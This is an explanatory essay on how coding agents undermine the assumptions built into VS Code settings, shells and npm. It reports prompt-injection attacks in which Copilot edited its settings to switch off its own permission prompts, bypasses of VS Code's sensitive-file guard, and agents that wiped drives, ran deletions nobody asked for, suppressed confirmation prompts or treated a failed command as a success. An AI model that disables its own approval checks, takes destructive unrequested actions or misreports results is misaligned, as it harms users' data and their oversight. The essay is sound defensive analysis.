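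Extending the review to MCP servers, environment settings and whatever researchers find next would bring back the separate warnings that VS Code's developers gave up in 2021. Blocking risky environment settings by name would have the same problem as listing Git's. Any program can give a meaning to any such setting, so Datadog expects every list to be incomplete. It recommends that developers think of trusting a project as running its setup script and, like Microsoft, favours isolating unfamiliar projects. Datadog sells security software for coding agents, but following this advice doesn't require buying it.

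Attackers already use project configuration this way. Datadog mentions three malicious packages that installed Claude Code hooks, which ran whenever someone reopened an affected project. In June 2026 the Miasma worm, a self-spreading malicious program, planted configuration for several coding agents and editors. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories as a result.

Unlike Git's local settings, this kind of configuration usually comes with an ordinary clone. The trust prompt would have been little use to someone opening an affected Microsoft project, because most developers have good reason to trust Microsoft. Anyone who had trusted the project before the worm arrived might not have seen a prompt.

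## What breaks when an agent can edit the tool's own settings?

When an agent can edit a tool's settings, a changed setting no longer shows that the user wanted the change. VS Code applies a new setting as soon as the file is saved, on the assumption that whoever edited it meant to. A coding agent can edit the same file, sometimes because text in a web page or bug report misled it. In 2025, researchers showed that GitHub Copilot could turn off its own permission prompts this way, and that many other AI editors had related flaws. VS Code now prompts the user before an agent edits sensitive files, but its developers have since used that protection to justify a more permissive default.

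### Why editors didn't ask about a changed setting

A person who changes a setting has to find it, choose a new value and save the file. Because that takes some effort, the change is reasonable evidence of what the person wants, and asking them to confirm it would mostly be a nuisance.

The assumption that the user wrote the settings never held for settings that came with someone else's project, and the trust prompt covers those. But an agent usually edits settings after the user has answered the prompt, and it does so from the user's own account. The settings file doesn't show whether the user asked for the change.

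Copilot, the AI assistant that GitHub and its parent company Microsoft offer in several editors, made this worse by the way it edited files. In agent mode, it saved each edit to disk immediately and then asked the user to keep or undo it. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, from August 2025, explains that this was deliberate, because the agent changes several files step by step, and that the keep button did nothing, since the edit was already saved.

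Reviewing an agent's edits to source code afterwards is mostly good enough, because a bad line usually does no harm until someone builds or runs the program, and the user can undo it before then. But a changed setting can take effect at once. When GitHub's researcher tested this, VS Code acted on a changed settings file before he could respond. Undoing the edit would have restored the file but not reversed anything that had happened in the meantime.

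### Copilot could turn off its own prompts

VS Code had an experimental setting that let the agent use all of its tools without asking the user for permission. Ordinary installations included the setting, and it could be turned on in a project's settings file, which Copilot could edit without approval. *GitHub Copilot*, a post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Embrace The Red, describes how a prompt injection could make Copilot turn on the setting, which immediately stopped the permission prompts and let the agent run commands on the user's machine.

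GitHub calls the permission prompt the primary defence against prompt injection. That defence could work only if the model had no control over whether prompts appeared. Here, the agent could edit the tool's settings without approval, and a single edit turned off approval for all its other actions.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft told him a few weeks later that it was already tracking the issue. As with the Git flaws, other people had found it separately: Markus Vervier of the company Persistent Security and the researcher Ari Marzouk. GitHub's researcher also found the same underlying problem in his own review.

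The flaw's public identifier is CVE-2025-53773. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) confirms a fix on 12 August, credits Rehberger, Vervier and Marzouk, and rates the severity at 7.8 out of 10. Microsoft knew of no attacks that had used the flaw.

The advisory lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, although Rehberger had demonstrated the flaw in VS Code, a separate Microsoft program. He wrote that the August updates fixed it, but a company that checked its computers against the advisory might not have realised that the flaw affected VS Code too. The advisory also classes the flaw as command injection, a general category for input that a program wrongly makes part of a command. This describes the damage better than the cause, which was that Copilot could change a setting it should never have controlled.

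According to Embrace The Red, the approval setting was one of several places where an agent's edit could lead to code running. Rehberger also noticed that developers often use several agents in one project, and because each keeps its configuration there, one agent could rewrite another's rules. He would prefer that a person approve every file edit before an agent makes it, as many other editors require. That would restore the step that used to show intent, but developers would have to answer many more approval requests.

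### The old editor under the new agent

Marzouk spent about six months testing AI editors and published the results in December 2025 under the name IDEsaster. An IDE, or integrated development environment, is an editor with built-in tools for running and debugging code. The Hacker News reported more than 30 flaws, 24 of them with CVEs, in products that included Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. Marzouk found flaws in every AI IDE he tested, which he considered the most surprising result.

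In earlier attacks, a misled agent typically misused a tool or changed its own configuration, while Marzouk's cases went through ordinary features of the editor. A prompt injection misled the model, the harness automatically approved the model's action, and an editor feature, often years old, then caused the damage. Some editor settings, like some of Git's, name a program to start, and the agent could change them. Other flaws involved the configuration of multi-folder workspaces, or a feature that contacts outside servers and could leak private data.

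Rehberger used CVE-2025-53773 to show an agent changing its own permissions, while The Hacker News lists it among the cases where an agent changed the editor's settings. It fits both descriptions because both kinds of setting could be in the same file, which Copilot could edit without asking.

Marzouk blames the makers' threat models, their assumptions about which attacks a product has to withstand. He says the makers "effectively ignore the base software" and treat its features as safe because they have been there for years. Those features were much safer when a person chose the settings.

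GitHub's own review supports him. VS Code's developers had made a list of trusted web domains to secure a different feature. Copilot's tool for fetching web pages used the same list to decide when to ask the user, and it checked addresses so loosely that some outside sites passed as trusted. GitHub reported that VS Code had separated the tool from the list and now asked before fetching an unfamiliar address. According to VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*, one older harness uses the list again, but it asks separately before the model can read the fetched content.

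Marzouk's criticism is a little too broad in the case of VS Code, since Restricted Mode already ignored dangerous project settings. Its developers had planned for projects that arrived with dangerous settings, but apparently not for settings that became dangerous after the user trusted the project.

The flaws that involved changing settings worked only if the agent could edit files without approval. The Hacker News notes that this was the default for files inside the project, so users were exposed even if they had never turned on auto-approval.

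Microsoft fixed CVE-2025-53773, while Anthropic addressed the findings about Claude Code with a security warning. Some of the flaws in Cursor, Roo Code, Junie and Zed received CVEs, but Kiro's did not. A flaw can receive a CVE without being fixed, so the 24 CVEs don't show how many flaws the makers fixed.

Marzouk advises developers of AI editors to give each tool only the access it needs and to run commands in a sandbox, an operating-system barrier that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. He advises users to open only trusted projects and files, but this helps less than it seems to, because strangers can often file public bug reports on projects whose authors are trustworthy. In GitHub's tests, the misleading text was in a public bug report.

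### VS Code starts asking about sensitive files

VS Code's main response came on 11 September 2025. According to VS Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), the agent must now ask before editing certain files, because a changed configuration file could immediately affect the user's machine. By default, these are files outside the project, files in common system folders, and dotfiles (files whose names start with a dot, which usually hold configuration). Users can change the list. GitHub had mentioned the feature in August, when it was only in VS Code's preview edition.

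This is a sensible compromise because the agent can still edit source code freely, and the user sees a prompt mainly when an edit could change how a tool behaves. The prompt comes before the edit takes effect, unlike the old choice between keep and undo. But like the Git fixes that named risky settings one by one, this protection depends on a complete list. The agent can change an unlisted file without a prompt, even if that file affects a tool.

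The same release changed the setting that turned on auto-approval everywhere. The VS Code team had seen people enable it "without thinking deeply enough about the consequences". Some believed they needed it to auto-approve terminal commands, which had never been true. The team gave the setting a clearer name and discarded everyone's earlier choice, so that anyone who still wanted it had to turn it on again. They also added a warning, which the team describes as "deservedly scary-looking".

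People had edited their own settings without an agent, and the team still didn't accept the edits as evidence that the users understood what they had changed. Auto-approval for terminal commands got a similar extra step and now stays off until the user also agrees to it in the chat window.

VS Code 1.104 also stopped automatically finding MCP servers that the user had installed in other applications, such as Claude Code. The only explanation in the release notes is that VS Code's support for MCP had matured. Installing a server in one of those applications no longer counts by default as agreeing to use it in VS Code.

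### A default that rests on two others

Four months later, the VS Code team removed a prompt. JavaScript projects usually contain a package.json file, which lists the packages they need. It can also define scripts, which are short names for commands that developers run often, such as the one that starts the tests. Developers run these scripts through npm, the standard JavaScript package manager, or its alternatives pnpm and yarn.

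Since VS Code 1.108, released on 8 January 2026, an agent can by default run a project's own scripts without asking if auto-approval for terminal commands is on. VS Code's *December 2025 (version 1.108)* (2026) gives two reasons: a user must already have trusted the project before an agent can work there, and VS Code protects package.json from the agent's edits. Users can turn this default off.

The team's choice is understandable, because an agent fixing a bug may run the tests many times and most users would approve every run. If the user trusts the people who wrote a script, and the agent can't alter it, then running the script is close to something the user has already agreed to. But the new default is safe only while Workspace Trust and the protection of sensitive files both work, and the team designed them for other purposes.

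If the user trusts a project whose scripts are malicious from the start, as the victims of the fake recruiters did, protecting package.json only preserves those scripts. When the user asks the agent to get the project working, the agent runs one of them without asking for approval. Before version 1.108, an approval prompt would usually have given the user another chance to refuse, although a weak one, because it would probably have shown little more than the script's short name. A legitimate project can cause the same problem if a later update adds a malicious script.

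Now suppose the project's authors are honest but the protection of package.json fails. A misled agent could change a script and then run it, so being able to edit that one file would amount to being able to run commands. Rehberger found something close to this in Copilot. Workspace Trust would not help, because the project's authors have done nothing wrong.

The protection for sensitive files had already failed once before the team decided to rely on it. VS Code's *Sensitive file editing guard bypass* (November 2025) reported that a misled agent could get around the check. The fix made the check cover files the agent created as well as those it modified.

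Two more failures followed in 2026. In May, Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) reported a flaw in the check that decides which files need approval. The flaw could allow changes to protected files "without the user's knowledge or consent", and Microsoft rated it 8.8 out of 10. In August, Microsoft's *CoPilot Chat Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) reported that an agent whose edits were auto-approved could write outside the folder the user had opened. Microsoft classed that flaw as missing authorization, which describes the problem more accurately than command injection did.

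Microsoft has fixed all three flaws and knew of no attacks using the two from 2026. The advisories show that the protection has needed repair about every three to six months, but none mentions package.json, so they aren't evidence that the default for scripts has failed in practice. A mistake in the protection also matters more now, because before January an agent that had wrongly changed a script would usually still have needed permission to run it.

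The protection is also narrower than the release notes for version 1.108 suggest. The current VS Code security guide warns that the protection isn't guaranteed to stop changes made by commands and other tools, and that auto-approval modes can bypass it. A script also mostly runs other files. If it starts the tests, it runs their current contents, which the agent may have just rewritten as part of its normal work. OpenAI's review of agent hooks in Codex has the same limit.

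The default is therefore a defensible convenience but offers weak protection. VS Code similarly describes auto-approval for terminal commands in general as "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", and recommends a sandbox or a container where prompt injection is a concern. Sandboxes can also involve misplaced trust. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) found that trusted programs outside a sandbox may later act on files that an agent wrote inside it.

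### Whose settings count now?

VS Code has since changed where some approvals come from. In the current Copilot harness, when a user chooses to always allow a terminal command or a website on their own machine, that choice is saved in their user settings, which apply to all their projects. VS Code passes these settings to the program that runs the agent, but says it does not copy the project's settings.

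A project's settings file should therefore no longer be able to add such approvals, no matter who edited it. This protects against the 2025 flaw more reliably than a prompt before each sensitive edit, because it doesn't depend on noticing the edit. The older harness still supports approvals tied to a project in some cases, and VS Code plans to remove it in February 2027.

Settings have also become a less reliable way to refuse permission. A user can write a rule that requires approval for a particular command, but before checking the rules, the Copilot harness may approve commands that only read data or that run in a sandbox. Those commands then run without a prompt. The exception is understandable because they can do less harm than most, but a user who wrote the rule would reasonably expect it to apply, and would have to read the documentation to learn that it might not.

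## Why does a shell carry out a destructive command without asking?

A shell carries out a destructive command without asking because its designers assumed that whoever typed it had already decided to run it. Any confirmation prompt has to come from the program the command starts, and many programs don't have one, or skip it when they aren't connected to a terminal. People made up for this by reading a command before pressing Enter and checking the result afterwards. Agents have erased most of a drive while tidying up one folder, with no attacker involved. VS Code now sorts agents' commands by risk, and the database company Prisma blocks agents from running one of its commands until the user agrees.

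### What the command line takes for granted

A shell works out which program the user named, splits the rest of the line into file names and options, and starts the program. It has no list of dangerous programs and no record of what the user was trying to achieve.

Most programs also act without asking. Prasad and colleagues advise that a program called "delete" needn't ask for confirmation, and many programs already work this way. Deletion from the command line is also usually permanent, because the standard delete commands bypass the Recycle Bin on Windows and the Trash on a Mac, which belong to the graphical file manager.

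Many Unix programs print nothing when they succeed, partly so that another program can use their output without stray messages mixed in. Each program returns an exit code, a number that is zero for success, but the person at the keyboard normally doesn't see it. Someone who creates a folder and gets no message assumes the folder exists, and soon notices if it doesn't.

Programs that do ask for confirmation usually have an option to skip it. These "force" and "quiet" options differ between programs, but they mostly exist for people who have already decided and for scripts that can't answer. A person who adds one has probably seen the question many times and got tired of it, while a model may add one just because the command would otherwise stop and wait.

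Running commands without asking suits people who type them all day, because confirming each one would be tedious. They still sometimes delete the wrong folder, but they know roughly what is in the folder and can interrupt a deletion that takes suspiciously long.

### When nobody can answer

Programs that do ask often test for an interactive terminal first. What they do when the test fails varies a great deal.

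Some command-line tools stop when they need an answer and no one is there to give it. Subframe's *CLI in CI & agents* describes a tool that checks the command's options for an answer, then tries a safe default, and otherwise exits with an error naming the missing option. Chatfuel's *Run it in CI, or without a terminal* explains why its setup program stops when it lacks a login credential. The code that displays its questions ends the program when there is no more input, so a script that reached a question it couldn't answer would report success without having set anything up.

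A program that doesn't run the test may wait forever for a reply. This is annoying, but a program that is waiting destroys nothing.

Other tools assume the answer is yes. The best-known example is probably npx, which comes with npm and runs a program from a package, downloading the package first if necessary. According to npm, npx asks before it installs a package that the project doesn't already have, but it assumes yes when there is no interactive terminal or when it detects a CI service.

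When npm's developers rewrote npx for version 7, they made it ask before installing anything, to protect people who mistyped a package's name. In CI, npx assumes the answer is yes. This makes sense because somebody wrote the command into a file, probably tried it, and perhaps had a colleague review it, so a question would only hold up the job. An agent, however, often writes the command moments before running it, and may have taken the name from an outdated page or simply got it wrong. If the agent's session has no terminal, npx also assumes yes, so it can install the wrong package without asking.

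The user may still see the package's name in the agent's own permission prompt. If the harness does provide a terminal, npx displays its confirmation prompt, and the model can answer it. So a person's chance to check the package depends partly on whether the harness provides a terminal, which few users know.

Stopping with an error seems safer, and Prasad and colleagues recommend it, along with naming the option that would supply the missing answer. Naming the option is right for most missing answers, but it is a poor idea when the missing answer is permission to destroy something. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes this problem in Prisma. When a database tool refuses to discard data without a person present, its error message often names the option that overrides the refusal. The agent is trying to make the command succeed, so "it does what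 the error says".

### The folder that didn't exist

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's agent for the terminal. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) reports that he asked it to rename its working folder and move the contents into a new subfolder. The agent correctly said that it couldn't rename the folder it was in, and proposed creating the new folder first. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent treated it as successful and started moving files to a folder that didn't exist.

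According to Gupta's analysis, the Windows move command then treated the missing folder's name as a new name for each file. Each file overwrote the one before it, so only the last was left. When Gupta couldn't find the new folder, he asked the agent to undo its work, and it tried to recover the files from that folder, which had never existed.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates the loss to 21 July and links to Gupta's report and what he presented as the full transcript. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse* says that Gupta later deleted his post on GitHub. A Hacker News comment, copied on the site frontpage, quotes him as saying he had "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows tool worked and wrote that part with AI help. The overwriting is therefore a plausible but not established explanation. The agent said only that the first command had "likely failed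 silently". Neither WinBuzzer nor ITPro reports a reply from Google about the loss.

Most people would have compensated for the silence by checking that the new folder had appeared, or at least by opening it after moving the first file or two. Gupta mainly criticized the agent for never making this check, which would have taken one harmless command.

Agents also make the opposite mistake. In an April 2025 post on Cursor's forum, *AI sometimes thinks terminal commands didn't succeed when they did*, a user describes an agent that moved or renamed files successfully, concluded that it had failed, and tried again in other ways. Sometimes it ran the same command twice. The user noticed that the chat occasionally showed no output from commands that had worked, and suspected the two problems were connected.

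### Tidying one folder, losing a drive

Antigravity is Google's AI editor, in which agents can plan and carry out most of a programming task. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026) records that Antigravity erased the D: drive of a user identified as Tassos M. on 27 November 2025. According to Windows Central's *This is a critical failure on my part*, the user was building an app and asked the agent to clear the app's cache (temporary files) so that a server could restart. The agent's later explanation was that it had targeted the root of the drive, the folder that contains everything else on it, instead of the project's folder.

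Two confirmation prompts might have prevented the deletion, but both were off. TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* reports that the user was in Turbo mode, which skips Antigravity's confirmations, and that the agent added the quiet option, which stops Windows from asking for confirmation. TechRadar also blames the quiet option for the failure to recover the files, but the command skips the Recycle Bin with or without it. The user tried recovery software without success.

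Google said it was aware of the report and was investigating. Other Reddit users told the developer to keep backups or run the agent in a container. The developer, who was new to this kind of tool, replied that nothing in Antigravity's setup had suggested these precautions.

By convention, a shell treats a typed command as intended. A person clearing the cache by hand would probably have caught the mistake, because they would have had a particular folder in mind and noticed that the command named only the drive.

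That explanation doesn't cover every case. The Cursor forum report *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive* describes a better-documented accident, from 15 June 2026, that it doesn't explain. The user had turned on automatic running of commands and asked the agent to move a project to another drive. The move worked. The agent then ran a command, without being asked, to delete the empty folder left behind. It described the command as removing one empty folder, and the command did contain that folder's full name.

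The fault was in the quotation marks, which tell a shell where a file name begins and ends. Windows has more than one shell, and they treat these marks differently, so the delete program started with the whole C: drive as its target. It deleted about 200 gigabytes, including most of the installed software, and the user had to reinstall Windows.

The evidence is unusually good because the user backed up Cursor's stored conversations before reinstalling. The conversations include the command, the agent's later note that a quoting problem had deleted the root of the drive, and pages of "access denied" messages for files that Windows protected. The user relied on an AI model to search the backup, but a Cursor employee replied that the account "matches behavior we already know about on Windows". The employee gave no date for a fix.

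The command has no undo, but most people would have deleted an empty folder in the file manager, which sends it to the Recycle Bin. Anyone who did use the command would have seen "access denied" messages fill the window and could have stopped it, perhaps with much of the drive intact. The agent received the messages only after the command had finished.

The agent also had a safer way to delete files. One step earlier, it had deleted a file with Cursor's own deletion tool, and the record includes the user's approval of that step. The record has no such decision for the shell command, although the command could do far more damage.

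Within weeks another Cursor user posted *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*. The agent had tried to remove one add-on for an image-generation program, but the user lost the program, some games and other files from the D: drive. Cursor's staff recommended a permission prompt for every shell command, but agreed with another user that reviewing commands doesn't catch this fault well, because the command looks fine as written. A cautious user could still use the prompt to refuse every deletion and delete the files by hand.

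Users of other agents have reported similar incidents. *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, on OpenAI's forum, describes a Codex agent that apparently deleted the whole project instead of a small temporary folder. The user infers that the folder's name was lost when one shell passed the command to another. In July 2026 an Antigravity user reported in *CRITICAL BUG* that the agent had wiped the C: drive when told to delete the session's working folders. The agent attributed this to a misread character. The user recovered most of the files from cloud storage.

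The Antigravity report is less clear about consent. It says the agent ran the command without confirmation under its default settings, but later says the agent often asked for permission and the user had got used to granting it. Another person in the thread replied that Antigravity asks before running commands unless the user has automated it. The user may therefore have approved the deletion.

The common cause is probably the way Windows shells pass file names to one another, which models from several companies seem to get wrong. The problem also occurs outside Windows. Docker, which sells isolated environments for agents, describes an October 2025 report in which Claude Code began a deletion at the root of a Linux system, and a later case in which an agent erased a developer's files on a Mac. These reports come from people who lost something, so they don't show how often agents delete folders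 without trouble.

### Judging a command by its text

VS Code addresses this by deciding which commands an agent may run without a permission prompt. Visual Studio Code's *June 2025 (version 1.102)* (2025) describes the first version, an experiment released on 9 July 2025, which used an allow list and a deny list. The agent could run a command without asking if the command's text matched an entry in the allow list, unless it also matched one in the deny list. Entries could match the beginning of a command or a more general pattern.

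The allow list was empty by default because the team hadn't settled what to put in it. They were considering allowing commands that print text, list files or show a file's contents, and denying commands that delete files, stop programs, download things or change file permissions. They were comfortable with this approach because Workspace Trust already gave some protection against prompt injection.

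VS Code 1.104 let organisations and individuals turn auto-approval of terminal commands on or off (GitHub, 2025). By version 1.108, in January 2026, the default list of approved commands had grown to include several read-only Git commands, a program that searches text and another that can both display and edit it, though some options and uses of these programs were excluded, according to VS Code. The same version also automatically approved a project's own scripts, let users approve a command from the prompt for the rest of a session or for a whole project, and showed them when a rule had blocked automatic approval.

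The exclusions show why this is difficult. The same program may display a file with one option and change it with another, so its name alone isn't enough to predict what it will do. Whoever maintains the list has to know every option of every program on it and keep up when the programs change.

A line can also contain several commands. VS Code's team wrote in July 2025 that they "try to detect" these and require approval for each part. To do so, the editor must parse the line as the shell will, and the rules differ between shells. The Cursor accidents show what can happen when a checker and the shell interpret a command differently. A checker that looked at the first user's command would have found the name of an empty folder.

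Whether a command does harm can depend on the folder it runs in. A command that empties the current folder is routine in a folder of temporary files, but the same command can delete years of work in someone's home folder.

An allow list copes with these difficulties better than a deny list, because omitting a harmless command from an allow list only causes an unnecessary prompt, while a user may lose data if a deny list omits a dangerous one. Cursor's staff acknowledged that its setting for prompting before deletions covers only some of the commands that delete files. The weakness of an allow list is that users complain about the prompts, and each complaint is a reason to allow more commands.

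The July 2025 notes mention another plan, an optional check in which a model would assess a command's safety. A model can compare the command with the user's request and might have flagged a deletion as odd for moving a project, but the text it read would still have looked fine.

Checking the folder that the command is about to delete would be more reliable. The first Cursor user suggested always requiring confirmation for deletions at the root of a drive, in the home folder or above the project, and Cursor's staff called a similar proposal "the right direction". The check works only if it runs after all the shells have finished processing the command's text. A sandbox that confines the agent to the project's folder protects the rest of the drive, whatever the command looks like. Someone in the second Cursor thread offered a test version of a tool that makes a copy before a deletion, so that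 the deletion can be undone. Cursor hasn't reviewed it.

### Who typed that?

Shells keep a history of past commands so that users can find and repeat them. After an accident, people often read it to find out what they did. Users can edit the history and it doesn't record results, so it was never a proper log, but on a personal computer it was a fair guide to what the owner had typed.

Since version 1.108, VS Code has by default kept an agent's commands out of the history of four common shells, as long as its connection to the shell is working. Users can turn this off. The release notes don't give a reason, but an obvious one is that a programmer who presses the up arrow expects their own last command and might rerun one of the agent's by mistake.

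So the shell history is now a better record of what the person typed, but it is worse for finding out what ran on the machine. Someone investigating a loss has to look in the agent's saved conversation instead. As the first Cursor user found, the conversation can also contain the agent's reasoning and the commands' output. But that user's conversation was on the drive the agent was deleting, and it survived only by luck. Cursor also kept a separate list of files its agent had deleted, but the files lost in the accident weren't on it because it covered only deletions made with the editor's own tool.

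### A command that refuses agents

A program can use the interactive-terminal test to detect that nobody is watching, but not that an agent is running it. Prisma, which makes a popular library for connecting programs to databases, decided to test for agents directly. One of its commands resets a database by deleting everything in it, so that a developer can start again. With the force option, the command did this without asking.

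In version 6.15.0, Prisma (2025) added a check that recognises Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Cursor, Aider and Replit. If one of them tries to force a database reset, the command fails. According to Prisma, the error message addresses the agent by name and instructs it to stop, tell the user what it was about to do, explain why the reset would be irreversible, and establish whether the database is for development or production. Once the user has agreed, the agent runs the command again and includes the user's consent.

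With this design, "force" still signals a decision already made when a person uses it, but no longer counts as evidence of one when the tool detects an agent. If agents tend to follow instructions in error messages, as Madden describes, it makes sense to use an error message to tell them to ask.

However, the check, which Prisma describes as a backstop, misses any agent it doesn't recognise. It also relies on the agent to report the user's answer honestly, because Prisma has no access to the conversation. The check applies to every database, including throwaway test databases, where the question is a nuisance.

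A year later, Madden concluded that it wasn't enough. He argues that such accidents are failures of the tools rather than the agents, and points out that older versions of Prisma suggested a reset whenever a database got into a state they couldn't handle. People followed that suggestion long before agents did. Prisma 6.5 had already stopped offering resets, and Prisma 8 has no reset command.

A developer can still make a change that destroys data in Prisma 8. The tool asks for confirmation first in an interactive terminal. Outside one, it blocks the change and lists exactly what the change would delete. Developers can approve deletions in advance, but only those in the current plan, whereas the old options allowed any data loss that followed. Each planned change also records which version of the database's structure it starts from, and won't run on a database in any other state. That should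 prevent many accidents in which an agent connects to the wrong database, though an agent with the database's password can still bypass Prisma.

Madden is promoting his company's product, and he gives no figures on accidents before and after. His argument is still a good one for a specialised tool, whose makers can see which command causes the most harm and find another way to do the same job. The makers of a shell are much less able to do this, because programmers and agents routinely delete files for good reasons.

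## What runs when an agent installs a package?

Until July 2026, installing a package with npm could run install scripts from that package and all its dependencies without asking the user. npm's developers assumed that a programmer had chosen the package and would notice if something went wrong. After a series of attacks on programmers and build machines, npm began blocking install scripts by default. npm didn't mention coding agents in its published reasons for the change, and an agent can run the command that approves a blocked script.

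### Why packages could run code

A package manager downloads packages from a registry, such as the npm registry for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. It also downloads the other packages that each one needs, called its dependencies, and then their dependencies, so a programmer who asks for one package may get hundreds.

Some packages need one more step before they work. A few contain C or C++ code that has to be compiled for the user's machine. Others download a large program, as the browser-testing tools Cypress and Playwright do, according to the security company Socket. An install script does this automatically. But npm ran any package's install script, with the same access as the user.

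According to the technical blog blog.stephane-robert.info, this behaviour has lasted sixteen years. Other designs were possible, since PHP's package manager, Composer, has never run scripts from a project's dependencies, and Go's runs no code during installation.

npm's default made sense if programmers knew what they were installing, but that was only ever true of the packages they had named themselves. Noticing a problem could also come too late. npm's *Make install scripts opt-in*, the 2026 proposal that led to the new default, gives the example of a mistyped package name. The wrong package's script runs "before the developer can notice the mistake and cancel".

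A similar proposal failed in 2021. JamieMagee (2026), who wrote the new GitHub proposal, *[RFC] Make install scripts opt-in*, recalls that the earlier one seemed too disruptive at the time. Since then, many package authors have started including compiled code in what they publish, so fewer packages need an install script.

### When an agent picks the package

A user who asks an agent for a new feature often doesn't mention packages. The agent chooses them, sometimes from memory, and models sometimes name packages that don't exist.

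If nobody has registered the invented name, the installation fails with an error, and the agent can look for the right package. But anyone can publish a package, and neither npm nor PyPI reviews a first upload. If an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and the agent gets no error. The attacker's code may then run in the agent's environment, as *PackMonitor* (2026) warns.

The usual baseline is a 2025 study by Spracklen and colleagues, who tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) asked five newer models the same programming questions in April 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named didn't exist. The one open model in the group, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the others, but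 the best of the five was no better than the best model in the earlier study.

Small models that run on a user's own computer may still do worse. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) flagged 179 of 823 package names (21.7%) from such models as invented. But about half of the flagged names existed on PyPI, so the share of truly invented names was closer to 11%.

These figures probably overstate the problem for a good coding agent. None of the five models Churilov tested is a current flagship, and all of them answered from memory. Churilov notes that agents able to look packages up might not make the mistake at all.

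Attackers don't yet seem to be exploiting invented names widely. Churilov tracked 2,282 invented names, and 25 had an owner about six months later. One of those 25 packages had contained malware. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers sometimes register such names to keep attackers from using them. More worryingly, the models also suggested at least 23 names whose packages had contained malware before the registries removed it.

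Agents choose a package's version as well as its name. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave two agents programming tasks that didn't mention any package. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, chose an outdated version in 29% of the runs that used the expected package. OpenCode, running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did so in 39%. Outdated versions often contain flaws that later releases fixed.

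Neither agent chose an outdated version on npm or PyPI. Both mostly let the package manager fetch the newest release. The npm result comes from only 17 runs, but if it holds more widely, agents using npm tend to install the newest release, even if someone who has taken over the package owner's account published it.

Sharma and colleagues' tool, YUL, checks each package an agent adds and blocks it if it is outdated or missing from the registry. This blocks a package name the agent made up only until someone registers that name.

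### The attacks behind npm's change

The proposal's main examples are attacks that did not depend on an agent's choices. In September 2025, the Shai-Hulud worm stole maintainers' logins during package installation and used them to publish infected versions of their other packages, compromising more than 500 packages.

In March 2026, attackers took over the account of the lead maintainer of Axios, a JavaScript library with more than 100 million downloads a week. They published versions that brought in an extra package, which Axios itself never used. The extra package's install script gave the attackers remote access to the victim's machine. The malicious versions were available for two to three hours.

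In August 2025, malicious versions of the build tool Nx stole logins from the machines where people installed them and misused AI command-line tools already on those machines. This misuse came after the installation, so the attack isn't evidence that agents choose bad packages.

The proposal doesn't list Nx among the attacks that justify the change, and it never mentions AI agents. GitHub, which owns npm, also doesn't mention agents in its June announcement of the new defaults or its July post on their release. In the online discussion, a commenter suggested having language models analyse install scripts, but nobody mentioned agents installing packages.

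npm's maintainers may still have had agents in mind. But it would be wrong to describe the new default as a response to them, since Shai-Hulud and the Axios attack also worked on programmers who typed the command themselves. The assumption that someone was watching had already failed on build machines, too. The proposal points out that many organisations install packages automatically whenever someone proposes a change to a project.

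### Blocked unless someone approves

npm was the last of the main JavaScript package managers to change. Yarn had blocked dependencies' install scripts by default since 2020. pnpm followed with version 10 in January 2025, and described the change as "aimed at increasing security".

npm 12 arrived in July 2026. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), it blocks the install scripts of dependencies unless the user allows them. It also refuses packages that come directly from a Git repository or from another web address instead of the registry.

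GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) explains that the rule for Git exists because a package from a Git repository could include settings that changed which program npm started as Git. The package's code could therefore run even if the user had turned install scripts off. The coding agents in the GitSpawn findings had much the same problem.

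Blocking install scripts would have stopped the Axios attack, because nothing else would have run the extra package. It helps less with a bad package that the agent chose itself. The proposal argues that without a script, a mistyped package does nothing until a program imports it, which gives a person time to notice. But an agent usually installs a package to use it right away, and may import it seconds later by running the tests. npx exists to run a package's program, so blocking the install script leaves most of the risk in place.

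npm 12 still runs the scripts of the project itself, which the proposal describes as "under the developer's direct control". That isn't true of a project from a fake recruiter, or of one that a misled agent has just edited. The change also does nothing for Python, where installing a package from its source code can still run code, and where all five of Churilov's models invented names more often than in JavaScript.

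### An agent can give the approval

At the end of an installation, npm lists the packages whose scripts it skipped. The user can approve or refuse each one, and npm records the decision in the project's package.json file. By default, an approval covers only the installed version, so an update needs a new approval, while a refusal covers every version. npm ignores any such decisions recorded inside a dependency, so a package can't approve its own scripts.

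GitHub recommends saving the list with the project so that the whole team shares it. Anyone who downloads the project then gets its authors' approvals too. An approved script can also download something different each time it runs, as a commenter on the proposal pointed out, and the person who approved it may not realize this.

The list is carefully designed, but it doesn't show who made the decision, so an agent's saved approval would look the same as a person's. npm's documentation describes an ordinary command that can approve every waiting script at once, and mentions no check that a person is running it. An agent that has to get a project working has an obvious reason to use this command, because some packages don't work until their scripts have run. npm also lists the scripts it skipped, and agents may well act on that list, as Madden saw them do with suggestions in database error messages.

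Any check on the agent therefore has to come from its harness, and VS Code's protection of package.json may not cover changes made by commands. Whether the agent is checked depends largely on whether the user has let it run such commands without a permission prompt.

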